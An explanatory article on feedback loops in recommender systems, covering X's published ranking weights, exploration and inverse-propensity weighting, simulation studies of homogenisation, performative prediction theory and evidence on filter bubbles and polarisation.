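# Feedback loops in recommender systems and the limits of a single optimiser

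## How a recommender system chooses, and whom its choices affect

A recommender system is software that scores items for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. The items can be posts, films, products, driving routes or people to follow. Early systems, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, mostly found people who had liked the same films as a given user and suggested what else those people had liked. The Netflix Prize, a public contest that opened in 2006, turned the field towards predicting one number for every pair of user and item, as De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) recount in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. By their account, recommended content now makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on online platforms.

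A recommender's choices affect more than the person using it. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 studies covering social media, online retail, urban mapping and generative AI, and separates effects on individual users from effects on items and on the system as a whole. A shop's recommender may lead one customer to spend more, raise the sales of one product, or change total consumption, and each of these effects has to be measured separately.

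### One request on a large platform

X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a request through the version released in 2025. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. For each remaining post, a ranking model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it or take each of a dozen other actions. The software combines those predictions into one score per post, filters the posts again, sorts them and mixes in advertisements.

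X published a rewritten system in January 2026, with the same sequence of stages. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code in the August 2026 release, reports that a few thousand candidate posts enter the system, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares to replace posts that later safety checks remove.

Retrieval, the stage that finds candidates, has to compare one user with millions of posts, so the comparison must be cheap. The usual method represents users and items as lists of numbers, called vectors, and multiplies them:

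s(u,i) = p_u · q_i

Here p_u is the vector for user u and q_i is the vector for item i. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. De Pasquale and colleagues say the vectors typically have 20 to 100 entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the entries stand for romance and comedy, in that order, and a user, Maya, has the vector (0.9, 0.2). Film A, a romance, has the vector (0.8, 0.1), and film B, a comedy, has (0.1, 0.9).

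- Film A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- Film B: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27

The system shows Maya film A. In practice, the system sets the entries by searching for the numbers that best reproduce the logged behaviour of many users. Nobody labels the entries "romance" or "comedy", and an entry may not match anything a person would name. X (2026) describes a current version of the method in the notes that accompany its code, in which one neural network computes the user's vector, another computes the posts' vectors, and the software keeps the posts with the largest products.

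### From predictions to a ranking

The shortlist then goes to a larger and slower model, which predicts a separate probability for each action the user might take. A weighted sum combines them:

S = Σ w_k p_k

In this formula, p_k is the predicted probability that this viewer will take action k, and w_k is the weight the platform attaches to that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish between estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting and can be tested against data, and setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment about what each reaction is worth.

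X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. A Russian-language report on the release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link and −234 for reporting the post. The table applies four of these weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Probability, post B |
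|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| **Score** | | **0.128** | **0.167** |

Post B ranks higher, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. If the platform cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, post A would score 0.088 and post B 0.047, so post A would rank higher with no change in any forecast about the viewer.

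The weights in the August code multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a comment the next day to correct them. Antipov notes that reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would have little effect without a large weight.

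The weights also change. Li and Gao record that the reply weight was 13.5 in the 2023 version. Mick, a user who follows the releases, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December.

After adding up a post's score, X adjusts it in a few ways. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and it lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that a single account cannot fill the feed. It can also move a little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

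### Engagement as a stand-in for what people value

Every action in the weighted sum is a form of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and purchases, which the platform uses as a sign of what users value. Platforms can instead ask users for *explicit feedback*, such as a star rating, which gives a clear signal, but most users do not rate things consistently. *Implicit feedback*, which the system infers from ordinary use, requires no effort from users and is far more plentiful, which is the main reason most training data record what people did rather than what they said they wanted. Platforms also have a commercial reason to use engagement data, because they profit from engagement and can use the same number to learn about users and to measure the business.

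User behaviour is noisy evidence of preference. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the standard examples: a click can be an accident, and a purchase can be a gift for somebody else. A missing click is even harder to interpret, because it may mean that the user disliked the item or that the system never showed it. Position also affects clicks, because people attend more to items at the top. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people now deliberately change how they click and linger in order to steer their feeds, so even "implicit" behaviour is partly an intentional signal to the system.

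What people engage with can also differ from what they would choose on reflection. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a way to detect this in young adults. Participants had one minute to scroll and react to a mock feed of eight posts. They also divided a budget of coins among types of content to show how much of each they wanted to see. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. A recommender system with access only to clicks would have shown that person more low-quality news.

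A further problem with adding the signals together is that a weighted sum lets any reaction make up for the lack of another. Li and Gao compared posts about the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, retweets and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sources, compared with 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility ones. They then tried 2,083 sets of weights in a simulation of X's 2023 ranking, and 74.3% of them widened the gap in exposure in favour of low-credibility posts. Holding back posts with few predicted replies and quotes worked better, but it reduced the low-credibility share of exposure by a modest 5 to 8% at the settings they favour. The simulation used simulated users and an algorithm X has since replaced, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for today's feed. X still adds the signals together, however, so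 one reaction can still make up for the lack of another.

### The loop in two equations

Four kinds of party have a stake in each recommendation. The *user* receives it. The *platform* runs the system and earns money from its use. The *creator*, such as a video maker, publisher or seller, supplies items and gains or loses exposure. A *third party* is a person affected by a recommendation made to someone else. The roles overlap because every user is a third party to the recommendations other users get.

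A feedback loop is a cycle in which recommendations change behaviour and the changed behaviour shapes later recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues write it as a set of linked update rules, one for each party. In simplified notation, the two at the centre are:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, r_t)

θ_{t+1} = h(θ_t, y_t)

In the first equation, x_t is the user's state at time t (tastes, habits, opinions) and r_t is what the system shows. The user's next state depends on both. In the second, θ_t is the system's state, which includes all the vectors and model settings, and y_t is what the user does. The equations are coupled because the system uses θ_t to pick r_t, and y_t depends on both x_t and r_t, since Maya can only click on what she is shown.

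Maya's two films show one turn of the cycle. Suppose she watches film A and the system adds a tenth of that film's vector to hers, which becomes (0.98, 0.21). Film A now scores 0.81 and film B 0.29. The gap has grown from 0.47 to 0.52, although Maya never turned film B down. Her taste may also have shifted towards romance in the meantime. The log would look much the same whether the system had learned her taste or helped to form it.

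De Pasquale and colleagues add that each party's state also depends on what other users do, which the two equations leave out, so no user's feedback loop is isolated from the others.

### One user at a time, or everyone together

An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision causes to a third party and that isn't considered in making the decision. When a navigation app sends a driver down a quiet street to save two minutes, residents hear more noise and the drivers behind wait in a queue, but the app counts neither when it scores the route for that driver. An externality can also be a benefit, as when one listener's reaction to an obscure song helps the system find other people who would enjoy it.

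People respond to the system and to one another, so where their responses settle also matters. An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing only their own behaviour, but it need not be a good state. Two video makers may both keep making angry clips because either would lose viewers by stopping first, even if both would be happier, and their viewers better served, if they stopped together.

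Per-user optimisation means choosing the best item for each user separately, ignoring effects on everyone else. Joint optimisation means choosing all users' recommendations together and counting the effects of each on the others. Write a_u for the item that user u gets and V_u for how well things turn out for that user. The per-user method picks each a_u to make s(u, a_u) as large as possible. The joint method picks the whole list a_1, …, a_n to maximise

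V_1(a_1, …, a_n) + … + V_n(a_1, …, a_n).

Adding up the outcomes is only one way to weigh people against each other. If a_u is the only recommendation in the list that affects V_u, the sum splits into n separate problems, and solving each one alone gives the joint answer, provided the scores measure the outcomes correctly. If V_u also depends on other people's recommendations, choosing each recommendation separately may still give the joint answer, but it isn't guaranteed to.

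Suppose Maya and Tom both want dinner, and restaurant A has one free seat. Maya values A at 0.9 and B at 0.8; Tom values A at 0.9 and B at 0.3. Per-user optimisation sends both to A, where only one of them can eat, for a total value of 0.9. Joint optimisation sends Tom to A and Maya to B, for a total of 1.7, although Maya gets 0.1 less than she would have at A.

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) set out the assumptions needed for the per-user method to be right. They imagine a recommender that knows every user's tastes perfectly, users whose tastes never change, and predictions that hold even for items nobody has made yet. If the set of items is fixed, the best policy is to give each user the closest match, and the decision for one user is independent of the decision for any other. They then let the recommender decide what creators make. The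 decisions are no longer independent, because moving a creator towards one group of users takes that creator away from another. They wrote that few if any large platforms optimised at this level.

Much of that is because the per-user method takes less computation. For 1,000 users and 100 items, it needs 100,000 scores, whereas the number of possible joint lists is 100 to the power of 1,000, or a one followed by 2,000 zeros. A planner would not need to check them all, and some joint problems have efficient solutions, but each requires a model of how people affect one another, which the per-user method doesn't need. Separate scores are also easy to reuse. X's ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates so that the software can store the result. JOPR reports that a user who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed built from stored scores.

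Real systems do not follow the per-user method to the letter. X's lift for small accounts gives a creator some exposure that the viewer's own score would not have justified. But this is a patch on a ranking that the software otherwise computes one viewer at a time, and the condition behind that method fails by four routes:

- Shared training data: the system fits one model to everybody's logs, so Tom's clicks today alter the scores behind Maya's recommendations tomorrow.
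- Influence between users: people imitate, answer and persuade one another, so a post can change the views of someone who never saw it.
- Creators' responses: creators move towards the topics and formats that draw engagement, which changes the choice open to every user.
- Scarce goods: a road, a restaurant or a rented flat has limited room, and each person whom the system sends there leaves less for the others.

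## How a system behaves when it trains on data it helped to create

Shared training data can link two users who never meet, copy or compete with each other. The platform logs what users see and click, retrains its ranking model on that log, and uses the new model to decide what everyone sees next. One user's clicks can therefore affect what another sees. The log has no data on items the system didn't show, so the model can learn about them only from their resemblance to other items, if at all.

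### A bad start that never corrects itself

Suppose a system has two items, A and B, and users would click on each of them half of the time. The system shows each item once. The user who sees A clicks and the user who sees B does not, so the estimated click rates are 1 for A and 0 for B. If the system always shows the item with the higher estimate, every later user sees A. A's estimate drifts down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because A already has one click. B's estimate stays at 0 because the system never shows B again. Collecting more data this way only makes the estimate for A more precise.

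When two items are as evenly matched as these, the first two showings produce exactly one click half of the time, so this error is common. One user didn't click on B, perhaps for a reason unrelated to B, and as a result no later user sees it.

A little randomness corrects this. Suppose the system picks between the two items at random 10% of the time. B gets half of those picks, or about 50 of the next 1,000 showings. Around 25 of the 50 viewers click, B's estimate rises to about 0.49, and the system starts to treat the two items as nearly equal. Engineers use the term *exploration* for showing items to learn about them, even though other items have higher estimates.

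### What the corrections cost

Exploration loses no clicks in this example only because B is as good as A. If users clicked on B 30% of the time, the 50 showings would lose about 10 clicks, and the platform would keep losing about 10 clicks in every 1,000 showings for as long as it explored at that rate. A large catalogue makes the problem harder, because 100 random showings can reach at most 1% of 10,000 items.

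Platforms can therefore aim their exploration at the items they know least about. One family of methods, called upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each item's average click rate. In a common version the bonus is

√(2 log f(n) / T)

where T is the number of times the system has shown the item and f(n) grows with the number of rounds n. While B waits, its T stays at 1 and its bonus keeps growing, so B would return within the first few rounds. Another method, Thompson sampling, draws a random click rate for each item from the range that the data still allow, and shows the item with the highest draw.

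A user who receives an exploratory pick gets, on average, a worse item than the system could have offered, while later users benefit from better estimates. Exploration therefore has a positive externality, and a system that optimised for each user separately would explore too little.

A second correction, *inverse-propensity weighting*, changes how the system counts the clicks in its log. It divides each click by the item's propensity, the probability that the system would show it. In the example, while A is still ahead, the system shows A with probability 0.95 and B with 0.05. Over 1,000 showings A collects about 475 clicks and B about 25, so a model trained on raw counts would treat A as 19 times as popular as B. Weighting gives 475 / 0.95 = 500 for A and 25 / 0.05 = 500 for B, correctly showing that they are equally popular.

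Weighting makes the estimates noisier. Each click on B now counts as 20, so a few more or fewer clicks by chance make a large difference. B's corrected total would typically be off by about 100 in either direction, and A's by about 17. The platform also has to know and record the propensities. Weighting cannot help an item that has no chance of exposure, because the item gets no clicks and its propensity is zero, so the method works only if the system does some exploration.

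### From two items to a community of users

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied the same cycle in a simulated community of 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that retrained at every step. To measure how alike users had become, they paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had consumed divided by the number at least one had consumed. They compared the result with that of ideal recommendations based on the users' true preferences.

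After a single training, users' choices became slightly more alike than the ideal, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess grew with each cycle without making users any better off. Users who benefited less from their choices had generally moved closer to their nearest neighbours. Since tastes were fixed, the recommendations and the data must have caused these changes. The comparison between single and repeated training is imperfect because the recommenders that trained once had 50 steps of behaviour without personal recommendations to learn from, while the others started with ten.

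Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting the data, which in a preliminary test both raised users' utility and reduced the excess similarity. They urged platforms to log what the system recommended as well as what users did. Researchers also have reason to want those records, because tests of a new recommender on old logs favour methods that resemble the one that produced the logs. A new recommender that would have shown B gets no credit for it if the old one never showed B.

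*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user who becomes more interested in some items after clicking on them and less interested after ignoring them. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly drove them to extremes fastest, followed by Thompson sampling, UCB and random recommendation. Exploration usually slowed the drift, but it could also speed it up by helping the system find the items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure. In this model, the only reliable protection was to limit how often the user saw any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. Exploration can therefore correct a wrong estimate of what a user likes without preventing the user's interests from narrowing.

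### Two years of simulated retraining

These early simulations used made-up users, whereas *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from records of real consumption. One dataset held Amazon purchases by 1,021 people across 1,448 items, which appear to be product types, such as coffee, rather than individual products. The other held the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm across 9,254 artists. The researchers tested eight recommenders on each dataset. Every recommender trained first on the real data and then ran for 24 simulated months, retraining at the end of each month on choices it had helped to produce.

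The main setting was the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the system's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently. It was set to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. When choosing independently, the simulated user picked from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from the user's own history and 20% items new to that user. Each user consumed the same number of items each day as in the real records, and each configuration was run five times.

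Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a few items account for almost all purchases. They calculated it for all users' purchases together (the collective Gini) and for each user's purchases separately (the individual Gini).

| Outcome | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration across all users, as adoption rises | Generally increases, steeply with three recommenders | Changes little, and not in a steady direction |
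| Variety within each user's choices, as adoption rises | Changes slightly, with a gain for some recommenders | Increases clearly |
| Overlap between users' choices, as adoption rises | More than doubles with three recommenders | Increases by 15% at most |
| Variety within each user's choices, month by month | Falls at every adoption rate | Falls at every adoption rate |

The largest reported rise in concentration came from a recommender called SpectralCF on the Amazon data. Its collective Gini was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. A Gini of 0.71 would result if 29% of the items shared all the sales equally and the rest sold nothing, and a Gini of 0.95 would result if only 5% did. Both figures come from the end of the 24 months, so the rise is a difference between adoption levels, not growth over time. In one comparison of sample items under SpectralCF, coffee had 36% more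 purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets had 86.4% fewer.

ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, also increased sales of the most popular items on Amazon, but it increased sales of mid-ranked and niche items too. On Last.fm, it brought new listeners to niche music and gave the most varied results, both for individuals and for the whole group. Under both methods, the leading items on Last.fm gained extra plays mostly from existing listeners and attracted almost no new ones.

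It is less clear how much of the concentration comes from retraining. In the initial accuracy test on Amazon, SpectralCF's recommendations covered 1.7% of the items, and the other two recommenders with steep rises covered 4.1% and 7.5%. The remaining five each covered at least 39%. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57% of the items and caused little concentration. This suggests that much of the effect was present in the first recommendations, before any feedback. The experiment varied adoption but always retrained the recommenders, so, unlike the comparison by Chaney and colleagues, it cannot separate concentration caused by a recommender's narrow initial coverage from concentration caused by the feedback loop.

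The most accurate recommender on Amazon, SGL, covered 71% of the items, so accuracy did not require concentrating recommendations on a few of them. De Pasquale and colleagues attribute unequal exposure to the structure of ranking and feedback rather than to the choice of model. On Amazon, the problem did appear under many models, but the choice of model greatly affected its size.

The month-by-month results led the researchers to reinterpret their earlier work. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used only Amazon data and concluded that the loop made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating purchases overall. The 2026 paper found that with higher adoption, each user's purchases start out more varied but become less varied every month. A comparison made only at the end of the simulation shows the higher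 starting level but misses the decline.

That fall also occurs at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows the recommender. The simulated users choose mostly from popular items and their own past purchases, which creates a separate feedback loop. The recommender therefore cannot fully explain the fall, and the trend doesn't show that recommendations narrow what real people consume. There is better evidence that higher adoption concentrates demand, because it comes from comparing simulations that differ only in adoption. However, this result holds mainly for the Amazon data, and much more for some recommenders than others.

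### Corrections have to survive retraining

A method that reduces bias in one round may not keep doing so once the system starts learning from its own corrected recommendations. For their review, *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24, published between 2019 and 2025, that tested a correction over repeated model updates or on live users. Twenty-two of these dealt with recommender systems. An earlier survey they cite found that 115 of 127 studies had used only old data, without updating the model. The review also cites simulations in which corrections that worked at first failed to keep bias down over many rounds.

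The 24 studies cover a wide range of corrections. Five reweight the training data, and others change the learning objective, penalise popularity during training or reorder the finished list. It is hard to tell which corrections work best because the studies use different simulators and measures. Thirteen report only performance, such as click rates, and four report only fairness. Just six of the recommender studies report both. Live tests mostly measure performance, so a correction can pass a live test without anyone checking whether exposure has become less concentrated.

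Deciding what counts as bias is also difficult. Stoecker and colleagues note that a loop can do good by bringing a high-quality item to more people. A correction should remove the popularity that comes from early exposure and keep the popularity that comes from quality, but the log has no labels to separate the two.

Language models add another kind of data to the loop. In conventional systems, the recommender influences which choices enter the log, but users make them. A language model can also write user profiles, invent plausible interactions to fill gaps in the data, or name items directly. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) tested one system of each kind over five rounds of retraining, using data on films, books and local businesses. In the main experiment, they entered every recommendation into the log as if the user had chosen it.

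The recommendations leaned further towards popular items as the rounds went on, and the errors persisted. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote profiles of film viewers, the occupation it inferred did not match the record for 93% of them, and the rate stayed above 93% in later rounds. It labelled many viewers as film critics, an occupation not in the dataset. The system that named items directly also recommended items that were not in the catalogue, which made up 4% of its film recommendations, 7% of its book recommendations and 13% of its business recommendations.

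Park and colleagues then looked at attention, the weights by which a language model draws on different parts of its input. For 86% to 92% of users, the past item with the greatest weight was one the system had recommended in an earlier round. That share dropped to between 45% and 65% when real choices made up half of the new data. On the film data, recall, the share of users' actual choices that appear among the recommendations, had fallen by up to 6% over the five rounds, but it rose by 24% when half of the new data came from real choices.

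The result for real choices is more useful than the stress test, because no platform's log would consist entirely of accepted recommendations. The rates of invented items should not be applied to current products, because the system that produced them runs on OPT-6.7B, a small open model from 2022, and a platform can remove invented items by checking each name against its catalogue. Invented traits in a user's profile are harder to catch. Two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, also gave users occupations that were not on the dataset's list.

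### When retraining settles down

The simulations show how particular systems change over time. Performative prediction is a branch of theory about where such changes end. A prediction is *performative* when using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. As early as 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If outcomes respond to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

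Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, carried the idea over to models that retrain. A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a video platform decides how strongly to promote one category of video. Call the promotion level t and the average viewer response z. The platform earns

t·z − t²/2

where the second term stands for the rising cost of pushing other videos aside. Promotion also makes viewers keener on the category, so that

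z = 1 + 0.25t

The platform does not have the second formula, so it measures the current z, treats it as a fixed fact about viewers, and chooses the best t for it. With z fixed, the payoff is highest at t = z. Starting from no promotion, the platform measures z = 1 and sets t to 1. Viewers respond, z rises to 1.25, and the next retraining sets t to 1.25. The one after that sets t to 1.3125, and t eventually settles at 1.33, where z is also 1.33 and retraining changes nothing.

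A model in this position is *performatively stable*: it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. In general terms, write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear when the platform uses those settings, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error that training tries to make small. Retraining repeats the step

θ_{k+1} = the θ that minimises average ℓ on D(θ_k)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that these steps converge to a single stable model if

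ε < γ / β

Here ε, the sensitivity of the data, is the most the data can move when the settings change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least effort needed to rearrange one into the other. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and a sharper curve means that point moves less when the data change. β measures how much the slope of the loss can shift when the data or the settings change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever εβ/γ is below 1.

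In the promotion example, the loss is the payoff with its sign reversed, γ and β are both 1, and ε is 0.25. The distance to the stable level therefore shrinks by a factor of four with each retraining, from 1.33 to 0.33, 0.083 and 0.021. If viewers responded more strongly, as 1 + 1.2t, retraining would give 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, and would never settle.

The condition is tight, meaning that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is dropped. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is one half or more, and 1 when it is less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. The response jumps at one half, and when a response jumps, there may be no prediction that matches the outcome it produces.

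The theorem is not a guarantee for large platforms, because the neural networks they use generally do not have losses with the required shape. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people's behaviour depends partly on what they remember seeing before. Finally, the theory covers only one learner, while several platforms may be training on the same users and changing one another's data.

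### A stable model need not be the best one

In the promotion example, the stable level gives the platform a payoff of 0.89. A planner who knew how viewers respond would substitute the second formula into the first and get a payoff of t − 0.25t², which reaches its maximum of 1 at t = 2. The table shows what ordinary retraining does at each level.

| Promotion level t | Viewer response z | Payoff | Level after retraining |
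|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Even a platform that started at the best level of promotion would move away from it. At t = 2 it measures a response of z = 1.5. If that response were fixed, cutting promotion to 1.5 would raise the payoff to 1.125. But the response falls to 1.375 when promotion falls, so the payoff is 0.94.

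Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss on the data that model would produce. Testing for optimality therefore lets the data change with each model, while testing for stability holds the data fixed and checks whether another model would fit them better.

Ordinary logs allow only the first comparison. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the later work, explains that the data at a stable point give no reason to change the model, although a better one may exist, and compares this to an echo chamber. As a simple example, the system that never showed item B has a wrong estimate for B but collects no data that conflict with it.

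If the platform has little influence, a stable model is close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the data. With promotion limited to levels between 0 and 2, the bound is 1 and the actual distance is 0.67. If the platform has strong influence, there may be a stable model but no optimal one. For example, if viewers responded as 1 + 0.6t, retraining would still settle at 2.5, but the payoff would keep rising with every increase in promotion.

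The extra payoff comes entirely from the platform's influence over its viewers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of a change in the model into *learning*, which means doing better on the current data, and *steering*, which means shifting the data to where the model does better. In the example, moving from the stable level to the best one lowers the payoff on current data by 0.22, because viewers do not yet want that much of the category. Steering then adds 0.33 by making them want more of it, for a net gain of 0.11.

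"Optimal" therefore means best according to the payoff formula, which doesn't include whether viewers are glad to have become keener on a category. They might be, if they would always have liked it but had never tried it, but the platform would earn the same if they regretted it. *Performative Power* (2022) treats a firm's ability to steer people in this way as a matter of market power, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with a lot of it can move people towards more profitable outcomes for the firm.

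This gives exploration a second use. With items A and B, random showings corrected a mistake about what users already liked. If a platform varied its promotion level at random, it would learn how much promotion changes what users like, which it needs to know to steer them. Ordinary retraining misses the gain from steering because it treats users' response as fixed. A platform that corrects this mistake understands its users more accurately and has a stronger incentive to change them.

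Steering existing users can also make it harder to learn about other people. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish an app's existing users from all the people who might use it, and prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the existing users behave as the model predicts because the model has influenced them, while the wider population does the opposite. The model would then look accurate on the platform's own data until new users arrived.

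## How recommendations change users and the people around them

The promotion example assumed that viewers come to like a category more when a platform shows them more of it. Researchers have built that assumption into models of changing taste and looked for the effect in real users. People whose opinions shift talk, repost and follow new accounts, so they may influence others who never saw the recommendation.

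### A model of shifting taste

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a user's opinion on one topic as a number x between 0 and 1, where 1 is strong interest or agreement and 0 is strong disinterest. Each item has a stance r on the same scale. After the user sees an item, the opinion moves part of the way towards it:

x_{t+1} = (1 − α)x_t + αr_t

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one recommendation affects the user. Suppose users engage most with what they already agree with, so the recommender shows items with r = 1 to everyone above 0.5 and items with r = 0 to everyone else.

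With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 move to 0.595 and 0.405 after one item, and to 0.84 and 0.16 after ten. The gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.69, and approaches 1 if nothing else intervenes. The model predicts that users with almost the same opinion will end up at opposite ends of the scale if they start on different sides of the midpoint.

A platform can weaken the pull by mixing in items with a random stance. If one item in five is random, the average stance shown to the first user is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. That user's opinion then hovers around 0.9, and the other user's around 0.1, as long as neither crosses the midpoint. Their opinions are less extreme but still far apart. In simulations of 100 users over 30 steps, De Pasquale and colleagues found that more random content lowered both polarisation and engagement. Engagement fell because they assumed that people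 engage only with what they agree with, though they acknowledge that people also engage with things that offend or enrage them.

Exposure may not change taste in this way. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, builds preference models on three psychological effects. Under *mere exposure*, people come to like what they see often. Under *operant conditioning*, they move towards what has rewarded them and away from what has disappointed them. Under *hedonic adaptation*, their enjoyment returns to its usual level as novelty wears off. The models behaved differently in simulation, so a designer who picks the wrong one will expect the wrong changes in users. Models of polarisation have the same problem. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites Mäs and Bischofberger, who found that whether personalisation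 polarises people depends largely on the opinion model a researcher assumes. Researchers need data on people to measure how strong these mechanisms are, because simulations can show only that they are possible.

### What happens to real users

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* that a feedback loop can change what users think only if three causal links exist. What users engage with must affect what the system shows them, what it shows must affect what they think, and what they think must affect what they engage with next. The recommender determines only the first link, and the other two depend on psychology and the rest of users' lives.

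There is some evidence for each link in the feedback loop. Bots that watch partisan videos tend to be recommended more of them. Political advertisements and cable news change opinions slightly, and Facebook once changed the emotions users expressed in their posts by altering the emotional tone of their feeds. People also tend to engage more with information that supports their views, though usually only slightly. Stray and colleagues think each link probably exists in some form, but the studies measure different things in different settings, so their results cannot be combined to show that the whole loop occurs. A small average effect might also include large effects on a few people, or miss effects that build up over years.

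Much of the argument about recommenders and politics has used the term *filter bubble*, which the writer Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. Researchers have since defined it in conflicting ways. Some use it to mean that each user sees a unique selection of information, others that recommendations become less varied over time, and others that a group of people talk mainly among themselves. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates three conditions that these definitions mix together. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what personalisation shows a user. An *echo chamber* is a dense network of like-minded people who hear mostly from one another. *Polarisation* is the division of a population into opposing camps. A narrow feed may not change a user's opinions, and an echo chamber can form without a recommender.

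Some of the disagreement over whether recommenders polarise users disappears when conditions associated with polarisation, such as exposure to one-sided content, are distinguished from changes in attitudes. *Consensus or conflict?*, a 2026 review, found more evidence that recommenders create these conditions than that they change attitudes. Results also varied with the platform and the research method.

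The best-known evidence against the filter bubble comes from YouTube. Researchers cannot tell from viewing records, like Maya's log, whether recommendations created a taste for partisan videos or followed it. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) therefore used bots that imitated real people. They took 125 viewing histories from a US panel covering October 2021 to December 2022, deliberately choosing many with far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three clicked only on recommendations: one chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random video in the sidebar, and one a random video on the homepage.

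On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and the bots' viewing did not become more extreme as they watched more. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that viewing mostly reflected users' own preferences, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

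This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not leading typical partisan viewers to ever more extreme videos at that time. But bots have no tastes for recommendations to change, so the study tests only how engagement affects recommendations. The real histories also came from people who had used YouTube for some time, and earlier recommendations may have helped form the preferences that the bots copied.

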